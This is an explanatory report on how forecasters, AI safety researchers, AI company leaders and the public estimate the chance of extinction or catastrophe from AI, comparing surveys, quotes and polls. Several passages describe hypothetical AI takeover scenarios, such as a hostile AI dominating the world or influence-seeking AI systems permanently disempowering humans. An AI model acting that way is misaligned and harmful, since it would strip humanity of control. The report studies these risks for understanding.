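| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
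| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 2 |

The two sides were furthest apart on AI when measured in percentage points, which the Forecasting Research Institute listed among its main findings. As a ratio, however, the gap over extinction is almost the same for AI and nuclear war, and far larger for engineered pathogens. The pathogen figures deserve less weight because they come from a single survey after the tournament, without team debate. The organisers handled the question this way because their funders worried that discussing such weapons might spread dangerous ideas.

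The ratio between two estimates matters more if a government multiplies each probability by the number of lives at stake, because an eightfold difference in probability then makes an eightfold difference in the result, however small both probabilities are. The difference in percentage points matters more if the government wants to keep every risk below 1%. Only the AI experts' estimate for AI extinction is clearly above that limit.

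Superforecasters and experts gave virtually identical estimates of the risk from natural causes such as large asteroids, where scientists can estimate how often impacts happen from a record covering millions of years. If experts simply exaggerated every small probability, they would have exaggerated this one too. The two groups disagree about risks that have no such record, where people have to rely on judgement.

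Nuclear weapons fall in between, with almost 80 years of history but no catastrophe on the XPT's definition. Some forecasters started from a rate of zero. Others counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two hostile uses in 77 years, or tried to estimate how close the Cold War's near misses came to disaster. One team found that the choice of starting rate could change the estimate tenfold or more. The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that much of the gap between specialists and superforecasters on extinction comes from disagreement about the effects of nuclear winter, the cooling that soot from burning cities might cause, and less from disagreement about the chance of war. This would explain why the specialists' estimate was only double the superforecasters' for catastrophe but seven times theirs for extinction.

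Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Presumably they expected a nuclear war to end with some people still alive, while an AI with a reason to eliminate humanity might keep going.

### Why so few people changed their minds

In the first stage, before any discussion, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.5% and the AI experts' was 6%. By the end, these had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters lowered their estimate too.

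Even the experts' shift may have had little to do with persuasion. Karger suggests that they may have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention in the news. The change is statistically significant by the usual test, but Karger warns against relying on that. Such tests normally assume independent answers, which people who have spent months on the same teams are unlikely to give.

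The organisers and participants have offered several explanations for the stalemate, the simplest being that the debate was not good enough. It took place in writing on an online platform, with no minimum time commitment and nobody to help people find the source of a disagreement. Karger read the exchanges as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one typical unproductive exchange, an expert cited the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

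Fatigue probably made this worse. Superforecasters and experts had already been working for months when they met in the third stage, and some participants later said their motivation had faded. About half of the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Karger thinks the dropouts matter for measuring changes of mind, but doubts they distorted the final estimates much.

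But poor engagement cannot be the main cause. A smaller group of sceptics and worried participants later spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on AI alone, and their estimates barely converged either.

Karger and colleagues instead offer a psychological explanation. Ideal reasoners who share their evidence should move towards each other's views, so months without movement would be puzzling. It would be less so if people search mainly for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. Two of their findings fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where they could soon be proved wrong. They also overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

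Both findings count more against the high estimates than the low ones, but they have other possible explanations. Someone who expects AI to improve slowly at first and then very fast would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones. Superforecasters may also be hard to persuade of an unprecedented danger because they are used to expecting little change, which is often a good strategy on the questions that made their reputation.

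A third explanation is that people differ in their general outlook. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that they disagreed partly about how fragile the world is. If so, evidence about AI alone would not settle the disagreement. But Karger points out that the correlation could have a more specific cause, because someone who expects AI to make biological weapons or nuclear war more likely has good reason to raise all three estimates.

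### Metaculus and later estimates

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts, which it combines into a community prediction. Its forecasters are not superforecasters in Tetlock's sense, although some people are both. One of its questions matches the XPT's almost exactly: "Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?" In autumn 2025 the community prediction was 2%, from 76 forecasters. It was also 2%, from 142 forecasters, on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), which doesn't require AI to be the cause.

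The 2% figure is about five times the superforecasters' estimate and close to that of the XPT AI experts. But Metaculus predictions are not very consistent with each other. On a long-running question by the user jzima (2017), the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 1% in autumn 2025, half the figure for AI alone. Rounding, the allowance for up to 4,999 survivors, and differences in who answered could explain some of the gap. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* collected older examples, including a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 alongside an implied 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95%.

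The site's scoring makes this worse. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, but nobody can receive them if humanity dies out. A forecaster who wants points should therefore enter a number near zero, whatever they believe. A catastrophe with survivors creates much less of this problem, and the crowd gives a 35% chance that the population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters in the XPT put a catastrophe from any cause at about 9%.

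XPT participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters' 1% estimate, which assumes AGI by 2070, may therefore be a better guide to what they would say today than their 0.38% estimate.

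There is little newer evidence on extinction. In 2023, eleven people, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median of about 0.1% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but the organisers had chosen them because they doubted the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly questions superforecasters, AI experts and the public in a three-year survey, which it presented in *Introducing LEAP*. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round, in mid-2026, which included a question on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people. That question updates the XPT's catastrophe question, which produced the 2.13% estimate, and not its extinction question, which produced the 0.38%.

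## What do AI safety researchers estimate?

AI safety researchers give the highest estimates of any expert group, but the three main surveys of them had only 75, 44 and 59 respondents, compared with 2,778 in the 2023 ESPAI. Estimates differed by field in a similar way when the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned 550 people between 2012 and 2014. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

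### The surveys of 2020 and 2021

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or research centres in Oxford and Berkeley. The 44 who replied (38%) estimated how likely each of two causes was to make the overall value of the future "drastically less than it could have been". For too little technical safety research, the median answer was 20% (mean about 30%). For AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% (mean about 40%).

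Neither question mentions extinction or sets a deadline. Bensinger said that losing a tenth of the galaxies humanity could have reached would count as an existential catastrophe, so someone could give a high estimate while expecting people to survive and prosper. One respondent pointed out that the wording could describe either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that could have been even better, and gave an estimate between their answers for the two readings.

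Answers also varied widely by employer. On the question about AI systems failing to do what people intended, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, while those from OpenAI averaged 21%. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would fall from 40% to about 35%.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report on a similar group that they had questioned nine months earlier, in August 2020. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (56%). Their main aim was to find out which dangers these researchers had in mind. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

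- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems learn to seek influence, and humans go extinct or permanently lose control.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
- Developments in AI lead to a disastrous war between humans.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

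The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario, and 20% for "other scenarios". Respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or more, yet 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of them. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6. These researchers were worried about AI for different reasons and did not base their estimates on a shared theory of how a catastrophe would happen.

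The team released its figures for the overall risk separately, in a discussion of Bensinger's results. The median estimate was 10% with no deadline and 5% for the next 50 years. These figures covered both extinction and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that humanity falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Despite this broader definition, the 50-year median matched the machine learning researchers' 5%, and the median with no deadline was only twice as high. Respondents also estimated the risk if their own intellectual community did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median was then 25%, so they apparently expected their community to cut the risk by more than half.

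Bensinger's median of 30% is three times the 2020 survey's 10%, even though the 2020 survey also counted war and misuse, which should have made its figure higher. MIRI employees made up a larger share of Bensinger's respondents, which explains part of the difference, but the median among those who named another employer was still 26%. The answer format may have mattered more. The 2020 survey offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which suggests to respondents that low answers are normal, while Bensinger asked for a probability without listing options. Some of Bensinger's respondents may also have followed an online argument in which Bensinger had just defended high estimates. Two surveys of nearly the same community within a year produced very different medians, so neither figure is precise.

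### The 2026 summit survey

The most recent estimates come from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers asked people due to attend: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to publication, but did not report a response rate.

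The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%; the lowest answer was 5% and the highest 95%. Answers between 20% and 29% were the most common, but nine people (15%) answered 70% or more.

| Survey | Respondents | Event | Time horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
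| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse than it could have been, from too little technical safety research | None | 20% | 30% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse than it could have been, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| February 2026 | 59, response rate not published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

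Safety researchers may well have become more worried since 2020, but these surveys can't show it, because the questions and the people both changed.

Several respondents gave literal extinction a much lower probability than their headline answer. One thought it less than 10% likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another considered full extinction "fairly hard" to bring about and was thinking mostly of indirect effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. A third would not count a future without present-day humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The group's median estimate for extinction caused by AI must therefore be below 25%, perhaps far below, but the organisers did not ask respondents for that estimate.

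Differences in when respondents expected powerful AI explain little of the spread in their risk estimates. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. Respondents who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

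When the results appeared, one critic wrote that the organisers had selected guests heavily for sharing the views of a cluster within effective altruism that represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The critic also said that widely read memos by prominent members had promoted some of the priorities that respondents then endorsed. The organisers accepted the point about selection as fair for an event about existential risk, but they doubted that the memos had much influence because they thought many people had answered before reading them.

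The criticism is sound, but it doesn't show that 25% is too high for the field. Another commenter listed groups whose leading thinkers might be missing, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine learning researchers. More people from MIRI would probably raise the median, and more academics would probably lower it. Nobody has a list of everyone in AI safety to sample at random, so the size and direction of the error are unknown. The organisers warn that respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated work.

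### Individual estimates in autumn 2026

The estimates that reached the public in autumn 2026 came from individuals. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Evan Hubinger put the chance of literal extinction by about 2036 at more than 10%. Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, omitted the "more than". Maxwell also reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the figure applied to a future without proper safeguards, a condition that is not in the post.

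Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". The Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no time horizon for his estimate. His estimate could therefore be much less alarming than Hubinger's, because a 10% risk over a century is much smaller per year than the same risk over a decade.

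The most detailed figures are those of Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and once led alignment work at OpenAI. On 9 September Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that the danger grows. Humanity has a 96% chance of getting through the first year and an 85% chance of getting through all three, so if *r* is the yearly risk in the second and third years:

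0.96 × (1 − *r*)² = 0.85, which gives *r* ≈ 0.06

That is about 6% a year, up from 4%. These estimates are for loss of control, not extinction, though Christiano thinks most people could die after it. Christiano says the numbers are a rough way to express how big the problem seems and are not based on a model.

In November, Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high, but did not give a number. A week later, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treated this as an estimate of 10%, which would be more than double the 4% from September.

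Christiano could have made the same remark in September, because in ratio terms 4% is already closer to 10% (two and a half times smaller) than to 1% (four times larger). Still, Christiano's estimate has probably risen somewhat. Christiano told Patel that the risk would be "significantly more" than 10% if developers went full speed ahead, and Constantin reports that hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems had affected Christiano's view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the message as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. This paraphrase has no deadline and depends on a condition that the September figures did not include.

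Other safety researchers give higher estimates. In a discussion of the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, but mostly agreed with a colleague's guess that literal extinction would follow only about a quarter of the time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives MIRI's view that extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with methods like today's. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

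### Low estimates within the field

Many people who work on AI safety give much lower numbers, though they seldom appear in the news. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance that unsolved technical safety problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future above 10%. In the 2021 survey, only 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations answered more than 10% to a similar question about too little safety research. One person answered about 2% to both survey questions but thought it 94% likely that humans would one day build artificial general intelligence.

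In the 2020 survey, at least half of the respondents put the overall risk at 10% or less. At the summit, a quarter of the answers were 14% or lower, and no one answered below 5%. That is 13 times the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI, although the summit's question covered more outcomes.

### Why quotations are weaker evidence than surveys

Individual statements are often clearer than survey answers because people can explain what they mean. But they are poor evidence of what safety researchers as a group think, because nobody knows how many others would have given a different answer. If there were 1,000 safety researchers and only one in fifty put the risk of extinction above 10%, an alarming article could still quote 20 of them. Zeteo listed nine people because they were sounding the alarm, and Nanda's estimate comes from videos that Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned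 about AI risk, collected to share such worries with the public.

Posts with dramatic numbers also reach more people. Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views in Zeteo's copy. A post by Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who was also worried but did not know what probability to give literal extinction, had 506,000. Hubinger's job and earlier posting time probably explain part of the difference.

Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that Hubinger's job title makes a guess sound like expertise. Survey answers are guesses too, but a survey includes the 5% answers along with the 95% ones, and all its respondents answer the same question.

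Individuals can also give different figures on different occasions, so a writer can choose whichever suits the argument. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who is not primarily a safety researcher, as saying that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable figure to give governments. They also quote him in April 2024 as putting the existential threat above 50%.

Public statements may understate a group's concern. When Bensinger's results came out in 2021, a researcher who kept a database of risk estimates compared them with about 15 earlier estimates, many from people at the same organisations, and found that Bensinger's results would rank about fourth highest. One explanation was that people gave lower numbers in public to avoid seeming strange. Another commenter recalled doing this unintentionally when talking to people who might find high numbers off-putting. That pressure had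 probably weakened by September 2026, when Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest.

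## What do the heads of AI companies say?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given percentages, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have declined to give one.

| Leader | Date and occasion | Event | Time horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024, Abundance Summit | AI ends humanity | None given | 10–20% |
| Musk | October 2024, investment conference in Riyadh | AI "goes bad" | None given | 10–20% |
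| Musk | March 2025, Senator Ted Cruz's podcast | Killer robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | 20%, "maybe 10%" |
| Musk | 2025, X Takeover event | An outcome "like Terminator" | None given | About 10% |
| Hassabis | July 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | Civilisation destroys itself | None given | "Definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" |
| Amodei | 17 September 2025, Axios summit in Washington | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
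| Musk | 23 July 2026, interview with The Economist | Killer robots wipe out humanity | About 10 years | "It's not zero" |
| Altman | 30 July 2026, Capitol Hill | AI wipes out humanity | None given | "Very low" |

### The numbers and where they came from

According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". These add up to 100%, so he either ignored middling outcomes or counted everything short of a very good outcome as bad. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took "really, really badly" to include threats to the systems society depends on and serious misuse of AI, as well as existential risks. Amodei's probability of extinction is therefore presumably below 25%,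 but his remark doesn't show how far below.

Articles that repeat the answer often lose this distinction. Windows Central reported it as a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all". Other articles attribute a range of 10–25% to Amodei. Scribner presents it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", while Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, presents it as his p(doom). Neither says when he gave it.

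Musk's numbers have barely changed since 2024, but the outcome they describe has. At the Abundance Summit, he estimated the chance that AI would end humanity, according to Windows Central, which noted that he did not explain how he had reached the figure. In Riyadh, he estimated the chance that AI "goes bad", a vaguer outcome, as Fortune (2024) reported. At X Takeover, he said the future was 80% or 90% likely to be "awesome" and gave a Terminator scenario about a 10% chance, according to PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk*.

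Musk gave his own time frame only in his answer to Cruz. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes the answer from their interview, which premiered on 17 March 2025 according to The Singju Post. Even this answer covers a roughly fourfold range of annual risk, from about 1% (a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years) to about 4.4% (a 20% risk spread evenly over five years).

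Some writers have also attributed a 10–20% estimate to Musk from an interview in which he avoided giving it. In July 2026 Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded Musk of his 10–20% estimate and asked whether he had changed his view. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he replies that the risk is "not zero" and that he has decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again, he talked about the heat death of the universe. Yet the summary published with the transcript says that he maintained the estimate, and Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, presents it as his assessment in that interview.

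In the same conversation, Musk said it was "unlikely" that humans would still be in control in ten years, because AI would be further ahead of humans than humans are of chimpanzees. Because the AI Impacts question counts disempowerment, his answer to it might well be above 50%. But he also called "an age of amazing abundance" the most likely outcome, so he evidently does not regard losing control as doom.

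### Answers without numbers

Altman refused to give a reporter even a range for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). He said that anyone who could give an exact number must be better than him at statistics or predicting the future. His "very low" is hard to interpret, since a typical superforecaster and a typical machine learning researcher might both describe their own estimates that way.

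Altman said years ago that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated the remark in June 2026. It sounds more like a joke than an estimate. According to Windows Central, Altman said at the New York Times' DealBook Summit that he had faith researchers would find a way around the existential threats.

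Hassabis told Lex Fridman that giving a number for the risk would imply precision that doesn't exist (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He thought that uncertainty about how fast AI would develop and how controllable it would be justified perhaps ten times as much research into the risks. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, similarly said that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more would be a guess (Royle, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). Axios reported that Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high".

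"Non-zero" rules out very little, since the superforecasters' one-in-a-million estimate for extinction by 2030 is also non-zero. "Non-negligible" is more informative because it means the risk is large enough to act on.

The leaders' urgency has changed more visibly than their estimates. In December 2025 Hassabis expected artificial general intelligence in five to ten years, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). By May 2026 he thought it could take four years or less, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). In a January 2026 essay, Amodei warned of civilisation-level damage unless people act quickly and wisely, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes his view that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

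### Leaders who reject the worry

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who founded AMI Labs, considers any figure a wild guess but told Scribner's outlet that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The probability this implies depends on how likely he thinks nuclear war is. On the superforecasters' figures, it could be a percent or two if he means a nuclear catastrophe, or a tiny fraction of 1% if he means extinction.

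Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has criticised Amodei's warnings and motives. In 2025 he suggested that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called the accusation that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*).

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called doomsday scenarios irresponsible in a 2017 Facebook broadcast, but that remark is too old to be good evidence of what he thinks now. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, wrote in July 2026 that AI would very soon be better than the best people at almost everything and would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks".

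### What they have signed and done

In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Ibrahim signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. According to Royle, it said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war. Unlike Amodei's 25% estimate, the statement explicitly refers to extinction. But it gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

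Zhao's warning accompanied *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed that July. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. The letter warns of "a real risk" that AI systems which automate AI research will improve faster than people can understand or control them. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing down, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not mention extinction.

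The leaders went further in September, days after Coxon's resignation. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow the improvement of the best models. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within 24 hours. On Friday 11 September, Altman had told Shontell that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would defy his investors if he had to pause or stop development. He also said that OpenAI would not go public before 2027, because doing so would be "ill-timed" amid the safety concerns, and alluded to a pact with rivals.

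Six weeks earlier Altman had called the risk "very low". The two statements are compatible, since even a very small chance of killing everyone may be too large to accept. But someone who thinks the risk is above zero and accepts no gamble needs a reason to keep building. Martin offers one, which is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all held back. A company that stopped alone would lose its place without making the world much safer. This explains why leaders call for a joint slowdown while they continue to compete. The call is also easy to make, because no company has to act until all of them do.

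### Commercial motives

Many people suspect that warnings of doom are a form of advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. Axios reported that when Hubinger backed Coxon, some people saw "fear marketing" ahead of a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Quartz read Amodei's January essay as partly a "positioning statement". In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Michael Froman of the Council on Foreign Relations put to Amodei the cynic's view that Anthropic's talk of a mission was "all marketing". Shendruk argues that extinction figures also distract people from what is really happening in the industry.

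Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Musk gave his 10–20% estimate in Riyadh while xAI was reportedly negotiating an investment that would value it at about $40 billion, so he evidently didn't think the warning was bad for business. But this doesn't show that the warning attracted investors. When the leaders went from describing the danger to proposing a slowdown, shares in AI companies fell, according to Martin. Promising to build AI more slowly threatens future sales, even if warning that it is dangerously powerful may make the product look impressive.

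According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei told Froman that Anthropic had accepted such a cost when it delayed the first version of Claude by about six months for safety reasons, with "real commercial consequences". This is his own account, but it is better evidence of sincerity than another warning would be. Altman's postponed share sale is more ambiguous, because the public panic about AI that week was also a financial reason to wait.

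Huang makes a different accusation, that the leaders want rules that keep rivals out. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha calls this a familiar critique of Amodei and rejects it, seeing a sense of duty instead. A rule can still help a company whose leader sincerely believes in it. A limit on the most capable models would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI before any start-up, but it could also preserve their lead if it stopped others from catching up. Expensive safety tests for every developer would fit the accusation better. So would Musk's proposal, reported by Fortune, that the leading companies police one another and the government act only when one of them ignores a problem.

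Commercial interest can also lead executives to play the risk down. Scribner notes that investors and shareholders press AI companies to build quickly. Altman called the risk "very low" while visiting Washington to discuss AI policy and OpenAI's next models with lawmakers, and Huang sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* says that Musk's decision to be optimistic "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies are developing the AI and robots that he expects to replace human work.

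Coxon's account from inside the industry supports the suspicion that companies say less than their people believe. According to Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’*, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade". This is much stronger than Altman's language, but "could" is compatible with a very low probability, and the statement describes AI builders in general. Insiders have made the more specific charge that executives speak more mildly in public than in private, but outsiders cannot check it without a record of the private conversations.

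Differences within OpenAI are at least public. Christiano, now on its board, also said at the Hinton Lectures that there was "maybe" a 20% chance of AI disrupting normal life within a year, by leaving people dead, enslaved or harmed as collateral damage. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, objected that someone who believed this would not sit on the company's board. But a person who expects others to build the technology anyway may think it safer to be involved. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon accused Anthropic of this reasoning, and of racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed itself the only responsible company. Winnerman (2026), in *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, reported that Coxon left and gave up stock options to do so.

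## What does the general public think?

The claim that about half the public expects AI to destroy humanity comes from polls such as one that YouGov (2025) ran for Yahoo News. Between 23 and 27 October 2025, 1,770 American adults rated how likely each of five predictions about AI was to come true "at some point in the future". 20% rated the prediction that AI will destroy humanity "very likely" and 34% rated it "somewhat likely", for a total of 53% (the figures are rounded).

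This 53% is a share of people, whereas researchers and forecasters give probabilities. Most polls report only shares, but a few surveys have asked ordinary people for a probability, and the typical answers are far below 53%.

### Why 53% of people is not a 53% chance

Suppose that 53 out of 100 people put the chance of extinction at 10% and call that "somewhat likely", because 10% seems a lot for such an event. The other 47 put it at 0.1% and call it unlikely. The group's average probability is then

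0.53 × 10% + 0.47 × 0.1% ≈ 5%

Now suppose that the 53 put the chance at 60% and the 47 put it at 40%. The average is

0.53 × 60% + 0.47 × 40% ≈ 51%

A pollster would publish the same 53% in both cases. A poll like this could also make a group seem less worried than it is. If everyone in a group put the chance of extinction at 30%, perhaps nobody would call it likely, even though their estimate would be higher than that of the typical safety researcher at the 2026 summit.

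It is fairer to compare the share of the public who answered "likely" with the share of researchers who gave a probability of at least 50%. About a quarter of the safety researchers at that summit put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50% or more. In the 2022 ESPAI, 9% of machine learning researchers put at least 50% on an extremely bad outcome. Many people probably call something "somewhat likely" when they think its chance is well below 50%. If everyone used "likely" to mean at least 50%, the American public would be about twice as pessimistic as leading figures in AI safety, which is less plausible.

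Other answers in the Yahoo poll support this reading. Of the respondents, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Since these add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents called both predictions likely, although the two can hardly both come true. These people either meant something weaker than "more likely than not" by "likely" or did not check that their answers were consistent.

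### Polls that count worried people

Other polls have produced figures from 9% to 73%, largely because they asked different questions. The online magazine The Argument polled registered voters seven months after the Yahoo poll, and 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, about half of YouGov's figure (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

The public's answers depend heavily on the deadline in the question. In April 2023 YouGov asked about human extinction from AI without setting a time limit, and 44% of Americans thought it likely. Later that month Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that 22% of American adults thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. The two organisations offered different answer options, which may explain part of the drop from 44% to 22%. But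 Rethink Priorities used the same options for both periods, so the drop from 22% to 9% must come from the deadline.

Polls about "risk" produce higher figures than polls about what is likely. In mid-September 2026, the research firm Public First asked Americans, for POLITICO, how much risk there was that advanced AI would someday destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds warned of "moderate risk", but 26% chose that answer and 37% chose a stronger one. A machine learning researcher who puts the chance at 5% could reasonably call that a moderate risk.

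Answers about "concern" are even harder to interpret, because respondents may be describing how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone can be very concerned about a plane crash while knowing that one is extremely improbable. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* called YouGov's wording ambiguous, and Rethink Priorities made a similar criticism.

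| Pollster | Date | American sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | AI causes the end of the human race | 46% concerned |
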